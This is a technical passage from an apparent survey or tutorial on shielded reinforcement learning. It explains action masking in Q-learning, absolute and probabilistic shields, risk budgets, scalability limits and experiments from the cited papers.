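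In practice, the program replaces the network's outputs for blocked actions with minus infinity before taking each maximum. If the shield has memory, as in the water tank, s includes the shield's state. The masked greedy choice is also common for purposes other than safety. *No Prior Mask* (2023) uses it to shorten exploration in tasks with many redundant actions, such as strategy games.

An implementation should mask blocked actions in the target as well as in the greedy choice, though the target is easy to forget. Suppose the five-cell robot earns 0.1 each time it stays in cell 1 and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.9, staying there forever is worth 1. Suppose also that the estimate for "right" in cell 3 starts at 5. The shield never lets the robot try this action, so no stored transition corrects the estimate, whereas an unshielded robot would try it and correct the estimate. The unmasked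 target for "stay" in cell 3 is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the error spreads to other cells. If the robot slides two cells half the time, "right" in cell 1 ends up with a value of about 3.8 and "stay" with about 3.5. The robot therefore leaves cell 1, eventually reaches cell 3 and stays there, where it is safe but earns nothing. Starting all estimates low avoids this in a table, but a network's actions share weights, so training on other actions can raise the estimate for a blocked one.

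Stored data that include unsafe actions, for example from a human driver, can cause a related error. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with two paths. The first later splits into an unsafe branch worth 3 and a safe branch worth 1, and the second is safe and worth 2. With an unmasked target, the learner values the first path at 3 and takes it, but the mask then blocks the unsafe branch and the learner earns only 1. With a masked target, it values the first path at 1, so it takes the second and earns 2.

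Kalweit and colleagues also compared the two methods in a motorway simulator, where a DQN decided when to change lanes. They trained each version ten times on the same 500,000 stored transitions. The network with a mask only on its final choices never changed lanes in any run. The network with a masked target drove fast and was the only one to satisfy every constraint at every step. This is good evidence for masking the target, but it does not prove that the network is safe, because the masks came from traffic rules, a short-range prediction of other cars and a learned estimate of future lane changes.

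### Replacing an action after the choice

With a post-shield, the learner chooses from all actions, and the shield replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one before the robot acts. This works even with a policy that is already trained or a learning algorithm that cannot accept a mask.

The program must then decide what to store in the replay buffer. Suppose the robot in cell 2 chooses "right", but the shield substitutes "stay" and the robot receives reward r.

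| Stored transition | What the network learns |
|---|---|
| (2, stay, r, 2) | The true result of staying |
| (2, right, r, 2) | "Right" is another name for "stay" |
| (2, right, r minus a penalty, 2) | "Right" is worse than "stay" |

The first row is the natural choice for DQN. Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the action that the shield chose, and Krasowski and colleagues note that such transitions suit off-policy learners. But if the program stores only these transitions, "right" in cell 2 stays untrained and the phantom value from the previous example returns. To prevent this, the program must either mask the target or also store a transition for the rejected action. Alshiekh and colleagues update both actions, with or without a penalty for the rejected one.

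The evidence on penalties is mixed. Penalties improved training in tests by Krasowski and colleagues on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, but in one of the grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues, the learner found the best path only without them. In tabular Q-learning, a penalty cannot change which safe action is best, because the rejected action receives the value of its replacement minus the penalty. With a neural network, the penalty can also affect the values of safe actions in similar states. Since the shield prevents violations in either case, a designer can choose whichever trains better. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, leave the reward unchanged and add a separate loss for forbidden actions to DQN. They report fewer attempts at forbidden actions and faster learning than with standard DQN.

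A post-shield can also take a ranked list of actions and execute the first safe one. If a DQN ranks all its actions by Q-value, this is the same action that masked greedy selection would choose.

### What the proof covers

Safety follows by induction. The run starts in W, each state in W has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action keeps the robot in W whatever the environment does. The robot therefore never leaves W, which contains no violations. The proof does not depend on the Q-values, so the guarantee holds from the first training step and continues after training.

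Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, they construct an environment, consistent with the abstraction and the run so far, in which the action creates a nonzero risk of violation that no later choice can remove. The action may still be safe in the real environment. If the floor in cell 2 never makes the robot slide two cells, blocking "right" there is unnecessary, but a shield built from this abstraction has to block it.

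In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, behaviour missing from the abstraction can switch off the shield. The game counts any run that contradicts the abstraction as a win for the agent, because no strategy can guarantee safety when events fall outside the model. If "left" once moves the robot two cells instead of one, the game enters its "paradise" state, and from then on the shield allows every action, including "right" in cell 2. A designer would do better to treat the contradiction as an alarm and switch to a fallback. For states outside the safe set, Könighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined action such as braking or landing.

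A shield also preserves the convergence of tabular Q-learning, under two further conditions. First, the learner's input must include the shield's state as well as the environment's, because the two together form a new MDP. In the water tank, opening the valve may be forbidden now but allowed two seconds later at the same water level, so the level alone is not enough to distinguish the two situations. For the five cells, the robot's position is enough. Second, the shield must choose replacement actions by a fixed rule, which may be random as long as the probabilities don't change over time. Q-learning then converges to the best policy that the shield permits. DQN has no general convergence proof, so with a deep network the shield guarantees only safety.

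### The original experiments

The 2017 version of the paper covers both kinds of shield. The version Alshiekh and colleagues published in 2018 describes only the post-shield and replaces the Atari game Seaquest with a Pac-Man maze.

| Environment | Learner | Safety rule | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | Tabular Q-learning | No collisions, at most two steps in a row on a bomb | No violations, faster learning |
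| 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Tabular Q-learning | No collisions | No violations, best path only with a list of three actions and no penalty |
| Car driving round a block | DQN with four inputs | Never hit a wall | No crashes, faster learning |
| Seaquest | DQN with screen images | Surface before the oxygen runs out, and not without divers while it lasts | No violations, same score |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA | Level and valve limits | Best policy reached sooner |
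| Pac-Man maze | Approximate Q-learning | Never meet the ghost | Maze cleared from the first episode |

SARSA is similar to Q-learning, but its target uses the next action the agent takes instead of the best one. The car's DQN explored by choosing actions with higher Q-values more often. Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training.

These results show that shields work with several learners, but they are weaker evidence that shields speed up learning. A crash reduces reward, and in the car experiment it also ends the attempt, so some of the shielded agents' lead in accumulated reward comes directly from not crashing. In Seaquest, the only test with images, the shield did not improve the score. The shield there also had better information than the network, because it read depth, oxygen and the number of divers from the simulator. A robot would need reliable sensors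 to get this kind of information.

In a later demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver a package while a second drone tried to collide with it. They used a masked version of PPO, an actor-critic method, rather than Q-learning. Over five runs, the shielded drone never broke the safety rule and learned much faster than the unshielded drone, which eventually earned a similar reward after many violations.

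### Where the model comes from

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the method's main drawback, but argue that it is unavoidable because, when the set of safe actions depends on the state, the method needs some source of information about which actions are safe. Without that information, the five-cell robot could discover the ice only by sliding into the pit. The model can leave out everything that does not affect safety, such as the tank's heating costs or a drone's destination. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that provably safe learning is not applicable when even such a limited model is unavailable.

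*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) also restricts learning to safe states, but it does so by collecting data with a policy that never leaves the safe set and building the training target from that policy. The designer writes the policy by hand or derives it from a dataset. The policy must be random enough to explore but need not be good at the task. The paper assumes that the policy stays within the safe set, so the policy must encode the knowledge that a shield gets from its model. The paper acknowledges that ensuring the policy stays safe can be hard.

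A correct model may also show that no action is safe. For example, nothing a car does on a public road can guarantee that another driver will not ram it. Designers then often weaken the rule so that it excludes accidents that other road users make unavoidable. They can also accept a small probability of violation, which requires a different kind of shield.

### Less exploration and a policy that needs its shield

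Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a shield can slow learning, because experience of unsafe states can help an agent to generalise. A cautious model slows learning further. By moving right from cell 1, the robot could gather evidence that it never slides two cells, but a fixed shield would still block "right" in cell 2. A post-shield that always substitutes the same fallback makes the robot practise that action far more than the others. Choosing randomly among the safe actions avoids this problem. However, a shield also keeps the robot from spending time on states that it must avoid anyway. In tabular tests by Kalweit and colleagues, masking the target needed 25 per cent fewer samples than an infinite penalty for unsafe states with one unsafe branch, and up to 90 per cent fewer with ten.

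Another objection is that the network never learns to be safe by itself. A masked network was never trained on "right" in cell 3 and might rank it first if someone removed the mask. With a post-shield, the network may even have learned to rely on corrections. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require the shield to stay in place after training, whether or not training included penalties. Running a computed shield takes little more than looking up the allowed actions at each step.

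In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents trained with a shield outperformed agents given one only after training, including some trained with penalties of up to 1,000 per violation. The paper's explanation is that an agent trained without a shield may have learned a strategy that the shield's corrections disrupt.

### Safe robots that never reach the charger

The five-cell robot can avoid the pit by staying in cell 1 forever. If the charger is in cell 3, this behavior satisfies G ¬pit but not G F charger, and the shield never intervenes. The designer can use a shield for the safety part and an automaton-based reward for the rest. In the four-room building, the shield would block the two doors into the hazard. Only three of the seven pairs in the product could then occur, and no trap would stop Q-learning from trying every allowed action infinitely often.

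A shield can also keep the robot out of states from which success is impossible, even if those states break no safety rule. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that must not drain its battery before it reaches its destination. Similarly, a shield could forbid gamble B, the one-way door that may lead to a room without a charger.

They add that this is enough to ensure eventual success if the agent keeps exploring, for example with an ε-greedy policy. Suppose the robot is in cell 2, takes a random allowed action one time in ten and slides two cells half the time. Whatever Q-values the network outputs, the robot has at least a 1 in 1,200 chance of moving left and then sliding to the charger in its next two steps. Over an infinite run, it will reach the charger again and again with probability one. But this argument fails if the designer switches off exploration after training,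 as designers usually do. It also relies on a probability, whereas the safety proof does not. If the floor always made the robot slide exactly one cell, which the abstraction permits, the robot could never get from cell 1 to cell 3 under the shield.

A deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, which a shield can enforce. However, if the robot must be at the charger in cell 3 at least once every ten steps, the shield has to keep it there permanently, because nothing guarantees that it can return once it leaves. The new safe set therefore contains only cell 3, and the only allowed action there is "stay".

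## Shields that limit the probability of a violation

An absolute shield, which rules out every violation, can block almost every action in a random environment. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Macák and colleagues (2026) put such a shield on a robot in a slippery corridor with a pit, and it let through only 2 per cent of the choices that a reward-seeking policy made. The designer can instead accept a small probability of violation, say 5 per cent per run, and use a shield to keep the risk below that limit.

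### Minimal risk and delta-shields

Such a shield needs the transition probabilities as well as the list of possible transitions. From these, a model checker computes the minimal risk m(s) of each state, which is the probability of a violation if the robot acts as safely as possible from s onwards. It equals 1 in a state that is itself a violation. Elsewhere,

$$m(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,m(s'),\qquad m(s)=\min_a m(s,a).$$

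The delta-shield of Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compares each action with the safest one available. For a number δ between 0 and 1, it allows action a if

$$\delta\cdot m(s,a)\le m(s).$$

If the minimal risk is 0.01 and δ is 0.5, the delta-shield allows actions with a risk of up to 0.02. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows all actions. It always allows the safest action, so the robot always has a move. But where the minimal risk is zero, a delta-shield with any δ above zero allows only actions with zero risk, so it is as strict as an absolute one. An additive version avoids this by limiting the difference between an action's risk and the minimal risk instead of their ratio.

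Jansen and colleagues count only violations within the next ten steps, because over an infinite run every action may have a risk of 1, in which case risk could not be used to tell safer actions from more dangerous ones.

They tested the shield on Pac-Man, where the player collects dots while being chased by ghosts. The learner used approximate Q-learning with three hand-made features, such as the distance to the nearest dot, rather than a deep network, and trained for 300 episodes. With one ghost in a small maze, the shield raised the share of episodes won during training from 4 to 84 per cent. The share rose from 4 to 40 per cent with two ghosts and from 1 to 7 per cent with three. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the learner never won, with or without the shield. The shield looks only ten steps ahead, which is too few to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player, and once they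 have done so even the safest move is dangerous.

### Small risks that add up

A delta-shield tests each decision separately, so the combined risk can be unacceptable even when every decision passes. In an example from Heck and colleagues, recast here for a robot, the robot takes three steps and must keep its overall probability of crashing at or below 0.2. At each of the first two steps, it can choose a safe move or a shortcut that crashes with probability 0.1. The last step has an unavoidable crash probability of 0.1.

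The minimal risk is 0.1 at every step. Taking a shortcut raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so with δ = 0.5 the delta-shield allows both shortcuts. A robot that takes one of them stays within the limit, but a robot that takes both crashes with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. If there were 20 such shortcuts in a row, the delta-shield would allow all of them, and a robot that took them all would crash with probability 0.89.

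Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can break the rule with high probability. They mention a stricter test that would assume the worst possible decisions follow each action. An action that passed would be safe whatever came next, but in some states no action would pass.

Könighofer and colleagues prefer the local test even though they know this weakness. Their shield allows an action if the minimal risk over a fixed number of steps afterwards is at most a threshold. In their example, a robot can take an action with a 10 per cent risk of a violation at each of four steps, and the rule allows a total risk of 10 per cent. The shield allows the action every time, so the total risk is 34 per cent. They object that a shield that tracks accumulated risk would block actions because of earlier risks the robot has already survived, and that such shields tend to be conservative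 and hard to compute. The local test ensures that a low-risk continuation exists after each decision, but it does not enforce the limit on the whole run's risk that a designer requests by writing "at most 10 per cent".

Tolerating some risk can also help the learner. In a second demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver a package past buildings in a gusty wind. The shield used thresholds of 0, 3 and 5 per cent over 20 steps, and the learner was masked PPO, as in their test with a hostile drone. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. With a threshold of 3 or 5 per cent, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than it did with no shield or with a threshold of zero. The zero threshold forced it to fly all the way round the buildings.

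### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

An absolute shield is safe and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for any allowed risk strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield has both properties.

Suppose a lift takes the robot to a left or a right room with equal probability. Each room has a safe door and a fatal door, and the designer allows a risk of 0.5. A policy that uses the fatal door in only one of the rooms, whether left or right, has a risk of exactly 0.5, so it is safe. A policy that uses the fatal door in both rooms always ends in a violation.

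The robot is now in the left room, and its policy chooses the fatal door. If the shield blocks this choice, it interferes with the safe policy that takes risks only on the left. If the shield allows this choice, it must block the fatal door on the right to rule out the unsafe policy that uses both doors, which interferes with the safe policy that takes risks only on the right. The correct decision depends on what the policy would have done in the other room, but the shield observes only the room that the robot has reached.

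The argument also works for limits other than 0.5. It applies to a limit of 0.1 if only one run in five reaches the lift and the rest are safe, and to a limit of 0.9 if the rest end in an unavoidable violation instead.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield that limits total risk must therefore assume something about the branches that the run did not take. Heck and colleagues define two shields that make opposite assumptions, and both keep a running total. Let ν be the allowed risk, $h_k$ the run up to step k, $\Pr(h_k)$ the probability of that run given the policy's choices so far, and $d_k$ the probabilities with which the policy picks each action at step k. The risk $m(s_k,d_k)$ is the average of $m(s_k,a)$ under $d_k$.

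The optimistic shield is based on the assumption that the policy takes the safest actions in all other branches. It allows the choice at step t if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\,\big[m(s_k,d_k)-m(s_k)\big]\le \nu-m(s_0),$$

and otherwise restricts the policy to the safest actions. In the three-step example, the right-hand side is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut uses up 0.09. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it. In the example with two rooms, a fatal door adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is just within the limit. The shield allows it in whichever room the robot reaches, and a policy that uses both fatal doors has a risk of 1.

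This shield becomes weaker as the run becomes more random, because it weights later risks by the probability of the run so far, which shrinks with each random step. After four fair coin tosses, even a certain violation adds only 1/16 to the total. The policy's own randomness has the same effect. Under ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1 and four actions, each non-greedy action has a probability of 0.025. Once the robot has taken one, the rest of the run can add at most 0.025 to the total. If the allowed risk is 5 per cent, a single exploratory move can therefore leave the shield unable to block any later action.

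The pessimistic shield is based on the assumption that the policy takes the most dangerous actions in all other branches. Let M be the maximal risk, defined like m but with the most dangerous policy in place of the safest. The shield allows a choice only if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\,\big[M(s_k)-M(s_k,d_k)\big]\ge M(s_0)-\nu.$$

The sum measures how much danger the policy has already avoided. In the three-step example, the maximal risk is 0.271, so the robot must avoid at least 0.071 before it may take a risk. The first shortcut avoids nothing, so the shield replaces it with the safe move, which avoids 0.081. This exceeds the required 0.071, so the shield then allows the second shortcut.

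The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe, and it interferes only when some unsafe policy could have made the same choices so far. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but its safety guarantee is weaker. Along any single run, the robot's choices match those of some safe policy, although its policy as a whole may be unsafe.

### Saturated shields and how to build them

A saturated shield is safe and cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the example with two rooms, it could allow the left fatal door and block the right one, or the reverse. It could also allow the left fatal door with probability up to p and the right one with probability up to 1 − p. None of these shields is better than the others, so choosing one requires a further criterion for which safe policies to give up.

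The table compares the shields for policies that do not randomise.

| Shield | Three steps, limit 0.2 | Highest risk | Two rooms, limit 0.5 | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-shield, δ = 0.5 | Both shortcuts | 0.271 | No fatal door | 0 |
| Optimistic | Either shortcut, not both | 0.19 | Both fatal doors | 1 |
| Pessimistic | Only the second shortcut | 0.19 | No fatal door | 0 |
| Saturated (one of many) | Either shortcut, not both | 0.19 | One fatal door | 0.5 |

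Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their general proof doesn't show how to find one, so they approximate one from data. The program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a list of recorded choices, each stored with the history that led to it. For each choice, it computes the highest risk of any policy that the shield would allow if it also accepted that choice. If that risk is within the limit, the program adds the choice permanently. If the record contains the left fatal door before the right one, the shield accepts the left and rejects the right. The order of the data therefore affects which policies the shield allows.

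The offline version takes its choices from an existing log, while the online version needs none. The online version blocks a risky choice the first time the policy proposes it, checks it after the episode, and allows it from the next episode on if it fits within the limit. Updating within an episode would be unsafe, because a robot would have its fatal door approved on the spot whether it arrived in the left room or the right, for a total risk of 1 in that episode.

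A memoryless variant uses only the current state, not the robot's path to it. It needs less data, since one recorded choice covers every visit to a state, but it cannot represent a rule such as "either shortcut, not both".

### What the shields allowed in practice

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four benchmarks: a corridor with 15 states, a power-management task with 797, and two drone-delivery grids with 1,859 and about 87,000. On each benchmark, they tested a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent that preferred safe choices, and an agent that chose at random. The minimal risk was zero in every benchmark, so the original delta-shield allowed exactly what the absolute shield did. The pessimistic shield behaved almost the same way.

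Each pair of numbers in the table gives the probability of a violation and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed, both as percentages.

| Benchmark, agent and limit | No shield | Absolute | Additive delta | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy, 10% | 12.5 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 10.0 / 20 | 10.0 / 20 | 0 / 2 |
| Power management, greedy, 5% | 47.9 | 0 / 77 | 47.9 / 100 | 4.7 / 84 | 5.0 / 85 | 4.4 / 84 |
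| Smaller drone grid, greedy, 20% | 24.0 | 0 / 21 | 24.0 / 100 | 16.0 / 54 | 20.0 / 66 | 5.4 / 24 |
| Larger drone grid, greedy, 20% | 91.2 | 0 / 16 | 13.9 / 92 | 19.7 / 73 | 20.0 / 74 | 0 / 16 |
| Smaller drone grid, random, 5% | 96.2 | 0 / 72 | 5.2 / 84 | 0 / 72 | 0 / 72 | 0.6 / 75 |

The additive delta-shield often behaved as if there were no shield or as if no risk were allowed. Between these extremes, as on the larger drone grid, it could allow more than the provably safe shields and still meet the limit, but only by luck. The online and offline shields used most of the permitted risk when the agent was greedy. With the random agent on the smaller drone grid, they gained almost nothing, probably because a random agent seldom repeats a history exactly. The memoryless shield did better there, and also with the random agent in power management. The optimistic shield failed badly with random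 agents, as expected from its formula. In the corridor, the robot fell into the pit in 73 per cent of runs, although the limit was 5 per cent.

The online figures come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, so they leave out later violations. A model checker computed the offline figures. The two methods can give very different results. In power management, the optimistic shield allowed nearly every choice the greedy agent made and had a simulated risk of about 16 per cent, although the same agent without a shield has a true risk of 48 per cent. The proof that the online shield is safe does not depend on these simulations.

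The shields needed modest computing time and memory. Including the simulation, the absolute shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 decisions per second, the offline shield 1,600 to 2,300 and the online shield 700 to 1,800. With episodes of 200 steps, the online shield slowed to 300 decisions per second on the smaller drone grid because it must store and check longer histories. No shield needed more than 500 MB of extra memory. In most cases the offline shield was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 recorded steps. The agents in all these tests had fixed policies, so the results do not show how well a network would learn under such a shield.

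### The remaining risk as an input to the network

Most of these shields make learning difficult for a DQN whose input is only the current state. In the three-step example, the optimistic shield allows the second shortcut only if the robot skipped the first, although the robot's position is the same in both cases. As with the water tank, the learning problem is an MDP only if the network's input includes the shield's memory, which here is the risk already taken or, equivalently, the risk still allowed.

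Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the shield around this idea. Each state is paired with a risk budget q, which starts at the allowed risk. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a budget q(s′) for every state that could come next, subject to

$$\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,q(s')\le q,\qquad q(s')\ge m(s').$$

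If the agent randomises, the first condition applies to the average over its actions. Before the lift moves, the agent has a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which permits the fatal door only on the left. It can also assign 0.5 to each, which permits the fatal door in either room with probability 0.5. This avoids the impossibility theorem because the agent commits in advance to what it will do in each branch.

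Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that depends only on the state and the budget keeps the total risk within the limit, both during and after training. The best such policy is also close to the best of all safe policies. Without the budget, a policy that depends only on the state might not match the best safe policy, which may need memory when rewards are discounted and risk is not. The proof requires upper bounds on the minimal risk, but ordinary value iteration starts from zero and works upwards, so it gives lower bounds if it stops early. The program must therefore use a variant that bounds the value from above.

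The budgets are continuous numbers, and a DQN has one output per action, so it cannot choose them directly. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, use a rule that removes most of the choice: whatever the action leaves unspent goes in full to every possible next state. If the agent always passes on its whole budget, the unspent risk b = q − m(s) follows a simple update,

$$b'=b-\big[m(s,a)-m(s)\big].$$

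A DQN could then take b as an extra input and mask every action that would make b′ negative. The replay buffer would store b and b′ with each transition, and the target would use the mask for b′. The total risk of a policy is at most m(s₀) plus the average sum of the risks its actions add. No run can add more than the initial b, which is ν − m(s₀), so the total cannot exceed ν. This holds even when the robot explores at random among the allowed actions, because the update to b never divides by the probability of what happened.

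In the three-step example, b starts at 0.1 and each shortcut uses up 0.09, so the robot can take either one but not both. In the example with two rooms, b is 0.5 in both rooms and a fatal door would use up 1, so the mask blocks both doors. The rule is safe, but it excludes policies that save their whole budget for one branch and policies that randomise deliberately. In a small example from *ProSh*, the best policy within a cost limit of 0.5 takes a risky action half the time, whereas a greedy DQN takes it always or never. *ProSh* permits such mixtures, but it replaces m with a learned estimate, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

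The online and offline shields do not reduce to one number in this way, because their decisions depend on the exact history. The online shield also changes after every episode, so the convergence result for tabular Q-learning with a fixed shield does not apply. A designer could freeze the online shield once it stops growing, or use the memoryless variant, which needs no extra input.

Whichever shield the designer chooses, the limit applies to each episode separately. If the limit is 5 per cent, a training run of 20,000 episodes may contain about 1,000 violations. To expect no more than one violation in the whole run, the designer would have to set the limit at 0.005 per cent.

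## Shields for environments too large to analyse in full

Every shield described so far comes from a calculation that covers all safety-relevant states before the robot acts. The largest benchmark in the previous section had about 87,000 states. A warehouse shared by several robots can have billions, and nobody has a usable list of the states in an Atari game.

### What a full calculation costs

To build a probabilistic shield, a program stores a risk for every action in every state and repeatedly updates the whole list. If the shield counts violations within the next 14 steps, the program updates the list 14 times. With no time limit, it continues until the values settle. An absolute shield needs less arithmetic, but the program must still store the states.

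Each thing that can vary independently multiplies the number of states. One robot on a floor with 100 cells has 100 possible positions, two robots have 10,000 combinations of positions, and five have ten billion. A door that can be open or closed doubles each of these figures, and the safety automaton multiplies them by its number of states.

Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021) introduced *TEMPEST*, a tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments. They tested it on warehouses with 6 to 60 shelves, where a robot had to avoid collisions over the next 14 steps. With ten times as many shelves, the model had 36 times as many states (186,624 instead of 5,184), because each state records the positions of two robots.

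For the Pac-Man shield in the previous section, Jansen and colleagues estimated that the full game has about 10⁵⁰ states. They reduced this to about 10¹² by modelling only what affects safety. Storing a four-byte risk value for each of four moves in every state would still take 16 terabytes, so they built the shield piece by piece from many models of about a million states each. This took about six hours for the largest maze.

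In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020), this calculation covered one ghost at a time, and the program combined the results during play. This saves a great deal of computation but loses information about the ghosts' combined threat. A move that is safe against each of two ghosts separately can still leave the player trapped between them.

Better algorithms help within these limits. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) computes shields that restrict how sharply a robot's movement may change as well as where it may go. In tests with a 60-second limit, two optimised methods were far faster than the basic one. One of them discards states before each round of the calculation, and it was the fastest when it could discard many. Every unfinished test ran out of time before it ran out of memory.

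*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) instead takes a trained neural policy and writes a shield for it as a program. Producing the shield took 112 seconds on average, compared with 337 for an earlier method, and the time hardly changed for larger networks.

### The Tempest and MiniGrid tools in 2026

Until recently, users had to parse Tempest's output table by hand to use it with a learner. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents Tempestpy, a Python library that removes this step. The user supplies a model of the environment, a safety property and a risk threshold. The library computes the risk of every action once, before training, and builds a pre-shield or a post-shield from the results.

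The user must also write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. A mistake in this function makes the shield look up the wrong state, so the guarantee depends on the function as much as on the model. MiniGridSafe, an extension of a popular collection of grid worlds, avoids this problem by generating the model from the environment's definition. It adds slippery tiles and other moving agents, and the shield can treat these agents as hostile. The new version of Tempest has an algorithm with guaranteed error bounds for such opponents, which earlier versions lacked.

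Two demonstrations used PPO rather than a DQN. In the first, a robot crossed slippery tiles beside lava. Shields with thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent kept violations rare, while an unshielded learner earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. In the second, a shield with a threshold of zero kept the robot away from a patrolling opponent, which the unshielded learner never learned to avoid. These thresholds apply to each decision, not to a whole run.

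Pranger and Könighofer report no state counts or computing times for these demonstrations. They acknowledge that Tempest stores every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to add symbolic model checking, which represents sets of states with compact formulas.

### Smaller models and separate shields

An abstraction can merge similar states as well as leave out irrelevant detail. Suppose a model divides a floor into squares one metre wide, and one corner of a square is icy. A conservative model must treat the whole square as icy, so the shield may keep the robot out of a corridor it could cross safely. Könighofer and colleagues warn that such imprecision can prevent a learner from finding its best policy. If the designer ignores the icy corner, the shield allows more actions but its guarantee is false.

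Another approach gives each agent its own shield. In a line of cars, one car's shield can guarantee that the car will not brake in a way that endangers the car behind. The shield for the car behind can then be computed using this guarantee, without a model of the whole line. In the case studies of *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, this reduced the computing time from hours to seconds, but the designer has to supply the guarantees.

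Separate shields can also forbid safe behaviour. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow doorway, where either can safely go through while the other waits, but both cannot go at once. A single shield for the pair can let either robot go first, but with separate shields one robot must always give way, because if each were allowed to go, both might. That robot must wait even when the other does not want to use the door. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loss in an earlier method that splits a joint shield into local ones. The paper's method searches a finite collection of local promises for a set that together implies the rule for the whole group.

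Incomplete observations make the calculation harder still. If a robot could be in any of 20 places, the shield must track which places remain possible, and there are more than a million possible sets of places. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides the environment into smaller connected models, so a program can compute their shields in parallel.

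### Computing the shield between decisions

A robot visits only a tiny fraction of the states in a large model, so online shielding analyses only the states the robot could reach soon. Könighofer and colleagues run this analysis between decisions. A robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until the next crossing, so the program can use that time to work out which exits are safe.

Starting from the current positions of all agents, the program lists every way the others might move before the robot reaches the crossing, with the probability of each. It then adds everything that could happen during a fixed number of further steps, called the horizon. A model checker computes the lowest achievable risk after each exit, and the shield applies the delta test from the previous section. If another agent makes a choice in the meantime, the program can update the result.

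They tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each player steers a growing snake and must not hit the other. With a horizon of up to 17 steps, each of 200 calculations took less than a second. With a horizon of 20, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. With a horizon near 30, the average exceeded ten seconds. Making the snakes 15 units long instead of 10 had little effect.

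These times are not directly comparable to the six hours for Pac-Man, because that calculation prepared the shield for a whole maze and each of these covers one decision. The time still grows exponentially with the horizon. Könighofer and colleagues also estimate the worst-case number of states by taking the horizon and multiplying it, for each snake, by the snake's length raised to the power of the number of crossings it can reach. With two snakes of length 10, two crossings each and a horizon of 15, the estimate is 150,000 states. A third such snake would raise it to 15 million.

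The computation has no guaranteed maximum time, so the robot may reach a crossing before the answer is ready. The method therefore suits robots that can safely wait, but not a fast-moving car or any task that requires a new decision at every step.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) added experiments with deep Q-learning. They trained networks for 270,000 steps on a game that rewarded cutting off the opponent, which requires getting dangerously close to it. Some shields also gave the learner a penalty of 100 for every action they blocked. Each trained network played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

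| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with a risk limit of 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with a risk limit of 0.01 and penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with a risk limit of 0.5 and penalties | 741 | 925 |

The second column is direct evidence that a DQN trained with a shield can come to depend on it. Penalties helped, but not enough to match the network that had learned from its own collisions. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties were hard to interpret because they applied to moves that might cause a collision several steps later. With the shield in place, all four networks did about equally well, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

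### Trained Atari agents and 43 safety rules

Online shielding still needs a model to generate the next states. For Atari games, the rules are hidden inside an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. The console's memory holds only 128 bytes, but these can take about 10³⁰⁸ different values, and few people know what any particular byte means.

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) developed a method to check and shield agents using only the emulator. They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, and their program detected violations from the number of lives, the score or the colours of certain pixels. The properties ranged from simple ones, such as not overheating the gun in *Assault*, to ones that required near-perfect play, such as scoring a strike with every throw in *Bowling*.

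They tested seven trained agents based on five algorithms published between 2015 and 2018: DQN, A3C, Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow. Each game began with one of 30 different waiting periods, after which both the game and the agent were deterministic. Each start therefore had only one possible run, so 30 runs were enough to determine whether an agent satisfied a property. The proof covers only those 30 starts, not other common test conditions, such as randomly repeating some of the agent's actions.

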